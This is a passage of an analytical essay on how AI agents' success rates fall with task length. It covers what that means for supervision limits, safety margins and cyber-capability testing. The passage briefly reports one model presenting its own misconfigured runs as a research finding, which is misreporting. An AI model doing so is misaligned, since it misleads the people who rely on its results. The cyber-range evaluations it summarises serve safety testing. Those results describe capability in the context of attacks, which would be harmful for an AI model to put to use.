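| 4 hours | 77% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 40% |
| 64 hours | 3% | 23% |

The steep system's 99% horizon is about 34 minutes, and the gradual system's is about 10 seconds. A company would have to supervise the two quite differently, though they would seem interchangeable if it compared only their 50% horizons.

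### Limits on length and checks on all work

The company can let the steep system work alone on tasks that take a person up to about half an hour. The system fails on about 1 in 100 half-hour tasks and about 1 in 400 fifteen-minute tasks. People can do the longer tasks themselves or check the system's attempts.

The gradual system fails on 12% of 15-minute tasks. To make it reliable, users would have to limit it to tasks of about ten seconds. Few jobs consist of tasks that short, so someone has to check everything it produces.

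Checking the system's work can still be worthwhile. Suppose a check takes a quarter as long as the task and catches every error, and a person then redoes the failed tasks. With the gradual system, people spend 25 hours checking and 23 hours redoing work for every 100 one-hour tasks, about half the time they would spend doing all the tasks themselves. Checking and redoing saves time whenever the system's success rate is higher than the check time as a share of the task time, which is 25% in this example. The gradual system meets that threshold on tasks of up to 54 hours, but the steep one only on tasks of up to 15 hours.

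When two systems have the same 50% horizon, the one with the gradual drop is more useful on long tasks if people check its work, but less reliable on short tasks if it runs unattended. The 54-hour figure is optimistic, though, because checkers also miss more errors as tasks get harder.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, they write, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They also suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into normal use.

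### How much margin a limit needs

A company rarely knows exactly how long a task would take a person. METR's estimates had a typical error of about 1.5 doublings. If true lengths scatter that much around the company's estimates, the steep system fails on nearly 4% of the tasks estimated at 34 minutes, instead of 1%. Tasks that turn out longer than estimated add more failures than the shorter ones remove. To get back to 1%, the company would have to lower the limit to about 14 minutes. These figures assume that the slope of 1.2 comes from accurately timed tasks, since a slope fitted to rough estimates already includes their errors.

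The horizon is uncertain too. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. A cautious company would plan with the lower end of such an interval. That would divide every limit by about 2.3, reducing the steep system's limit from 14 minutes to 6.

On tasks like METR's, however, lowering the limit might not reduce failures much. Because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, a system could fail almost as often on 6-minute tasks as on 30-minute ones. The company would have to test the system at the task lengths it plans to use. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, it would need the system to complete about 300 different tasks without a failure, which is more than the 228 tasks in METR's whole suite.

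Some industries require far higher reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If we extend the two logistic curves to a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the steep system reaches it on tasks of 37 seconds and the gradual system on tasks of about 60 microseconds. The second figure is absurd because failures unrelated to difficulty would dominate long before that point, so a fitted curve can't reliably be extended that far. These targets also cover only dangerous failures, while a slope measures how often a system fails regardless of how much harm each failure does.

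### Consistency and warning signs of failure

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. For a task with success rate p, the consistency score is

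consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five identical outcomes score 1 for consistency, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency stayed low even for recent models. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

The researchers treat reliability as separate from accuracy, but this measure partly depends on accuracy. A model that succeeds 95% of the time must score at least 0.81 on it, however its failures are spread across tasks. On short enough tasks, the steep system would therefore be consistent because it almost never fails.

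On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, consistency typically rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest, rather than dipping at the middle level, where successes might be expected to give way to failures. A falling success curve can produce this pattern if a model's success rates at all three levels are on the same side of 50%. A strong model then becomes less consistent as it goes from nearly always succeeding to sometimes succeeding, while a weak one becomes more consistent as it goes from sometimes succeeding to nearly always failing. These results can't show how steeply success falls, because there are only three levels and the differences in difficulty between them are unknown.

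A company could avoid checking all of the gradual system's work if the system could flag its own wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' average confidence matches their success rates better than older models' did. But on GAIA, recent models aren't noticeably better at rating their successes above their failures, and some of the newest are worse. The gradual system could report 77% confidence on every one-hour task, which would match its success rate but wouldn't show which 23% of the tasks need to be redone.

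### Real work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a first round in October. They graded the output against the requirements an employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%.

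*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap could arise because their performance falls at different rates as tasks get harder, or because they have different strengths. The tasks have no difficulty scale, so the results can't show which.

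Partial scores can also hide a sharp change in whether the work is usable. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently. If it meets 82% of them on average, only about 2% of its attempts meet all 20. At 97%, about half of its attempts do, and at 99%, more than four fifths do. Real requirements aren't independent, so the change would be more gradual.

Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making, one of Epoch's tasks, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Every other output in the October round would have needed revision. The requirements that models already meet may also be the easier ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.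 A reader who didn't check the setup could easily believe that finding.

OpenAI has a measure closer to a success curve. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks that staff delegate to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates for two ranges of task length, measured by how long the tasks would take a person.

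| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The ranges are one doubling apart, so the drop in log-odds between them gives a rough slope per doubling: 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, on either side of METR's 0.6. The lower October figure doesn't show that the curve became shallower, because an error of three percentage points in one of the rates would change a slope by 0.12 to 0.27, and the mix of tasks also changed between the two months. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to succeed, which would flatten the curve.

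The October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours, far below the 40-hour work week that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra. With a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.46, a system should complete about 85% of tasks that take 2 to 4 hours, but OpenAI's agents completed 46%. The delegated tasks and the standard for success differ from those of a benchmark, and some of the agents may have run on older models. Still, a company that based its limits on a benchmark horizon could find that its agents fail far more often than it expected.

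Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The gap is 2.4 units of log-odds. With a slope of 0.6, a task would have to become about 16 times longer for success to fall that far.

Some of that gap may come from differences in length, but a limit based only on length would probably allow many coding tasks that the agents can't do and block many checks that they can do. A system's overall curve may be gradual because it is better at some kinds of task than others, so a company should measure success separately for each kind before deciding to check all of the system's work.

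### Warning before a dangerous ability

For harmful tasks, the low end of the success curve matters most. Suppose a harmful task takes a skilled person 64 hours. The steep system has a 3% chance of completing it and the gradual system 23%.

If horizons double every 3.6 months and slopes stay the same, successors to both systems will reach 50% on this task in about 11 months. Systems with the gradual slope would have passed 5% about 26 months before reaching 50%, so testers would see occasional successes for more than two years. With the steep slope, testers would see occasional successes for about nine months before systems reached 50%.

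Even nine months may include only a few releases. Cotra reports that the time horizon METR measured rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Two jumps of that size would raise the steep system's success rate from 5% to about 50%. The curve for a single task is probably steeper than the average over many tasks of the same length. With a slope of 3, one such jump would raise the success rate on that task from 5% to 70%.

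The choice of horizon also affects which system looks more dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and that newer models have since exceeded the projections. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% reliability. We would expect the two doubling times to match if the slope wasn't changing.

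An 80% horizon is useful to someone who needs dependable work, but an attacker may be content with one success in ten. The two example systems swap places when we change the standard:

| Horizon | Steep system | Gradual system |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 3 hours 36 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 10% success | 28 hours | 360 hours |

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

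1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten attempts at a 64-hour task, this gives about 24% for the steep system and 93% for the gradual one.

These figures are too high because they assume that a system has the same chance of solving every 64-hour task, but 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data were all passes or all failures. Suppose the gradual system always solves 15% of 64-hour tasks, never solves 65%, and has a 40% chance on each attempt at the remaining 20%. Its average is still 23%, but ten attempts raise its success rate only to 35%, because retrying makes no difference on the tasks it always or never solves. With a similar split, in which the steep system always solves 1% of tasks and sometimes solves another 4%, its success rate after ten attempts is about 5%.

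The lower figures apply to a task picked at random, but an attacker may be able to choose a target on which the system sometimes succeeds. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

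If each attempt on one such target had a fixed 30% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Real defenders might notice early failures and make later attempts harder. But an attacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, so unlike an office manager, they don't need to check every output for hidden mistakes.

### The Zero Energy cyber range

In December 2026, AISI reported a much more abrupt change on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run.

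Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

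AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. No defenders were responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. However, the models worked without human help.

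One range can't establish that the curve is steep, even when results go from no successes to all successes. It gives only one point on each system's success curve, and measuring a slope requires results for the same system at several levels of difficulty. The range does show how sharply this task separates weaker models from stronger ones, which is closer to an item's discrimination.

The change in ability is also uncertain. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and 12 successes in a row with a rate as low as 78%, so the gain in log-odds could be as small as 2.3 or much larger. A gain of 2.3 takes fewer than two doublings of the time horizon if the slope is 1.2, but nearly six if it is 0.4, so the result fits either a modest improvement on a steep curve or a huge one on a gradual curve.

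A set of tasks at several levels gives a fuller picture. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran two of these models on its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

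GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, already solved about one in six of Irregular's Hard challenges. Someone who saw only the range results would have missed that warning. But the levels are a poor difficulty scale, because neither model did worse on Hard than on Medium, and Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. The sharp drop at Elite may reflect a real limit for both models, or those challenges may be much harder than their label suggests.

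### Safety thresholds and margins

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't specify how often the model must succeed, or how far below the threshold a model must be to count as safe.

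OpenAI applied a kind of margin when it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule that level out. Expanding the testing early was sensible given how uncertain the estimates are, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough to rule the level out. According to Constantin, AISI later said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

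Any numerical margin would have to depend on the slope. Suppose a developer wants to keep the chance of success on the 64-hour harmful task below 1% per attempt. With a slope of 1.2, the model's 50% horizon on such tasks must stay below about 4.5 hours. If the true horizon could be 5.5 times the estimate, as the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 suggests, the developer should act when the estimate reaches 49 minutes. A company that needs reliable work should plan with the lower end of the same interval.

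With a slope of 0.4, the horizon would have to stay below 80 seconds, even before allowing for error. Almost any useful model would exceed that, so its developer could not rely on the task being too hard for the model. The developer would need safeguards that work even when the model can do the task, such as access restrictions and monitoring for misuse.
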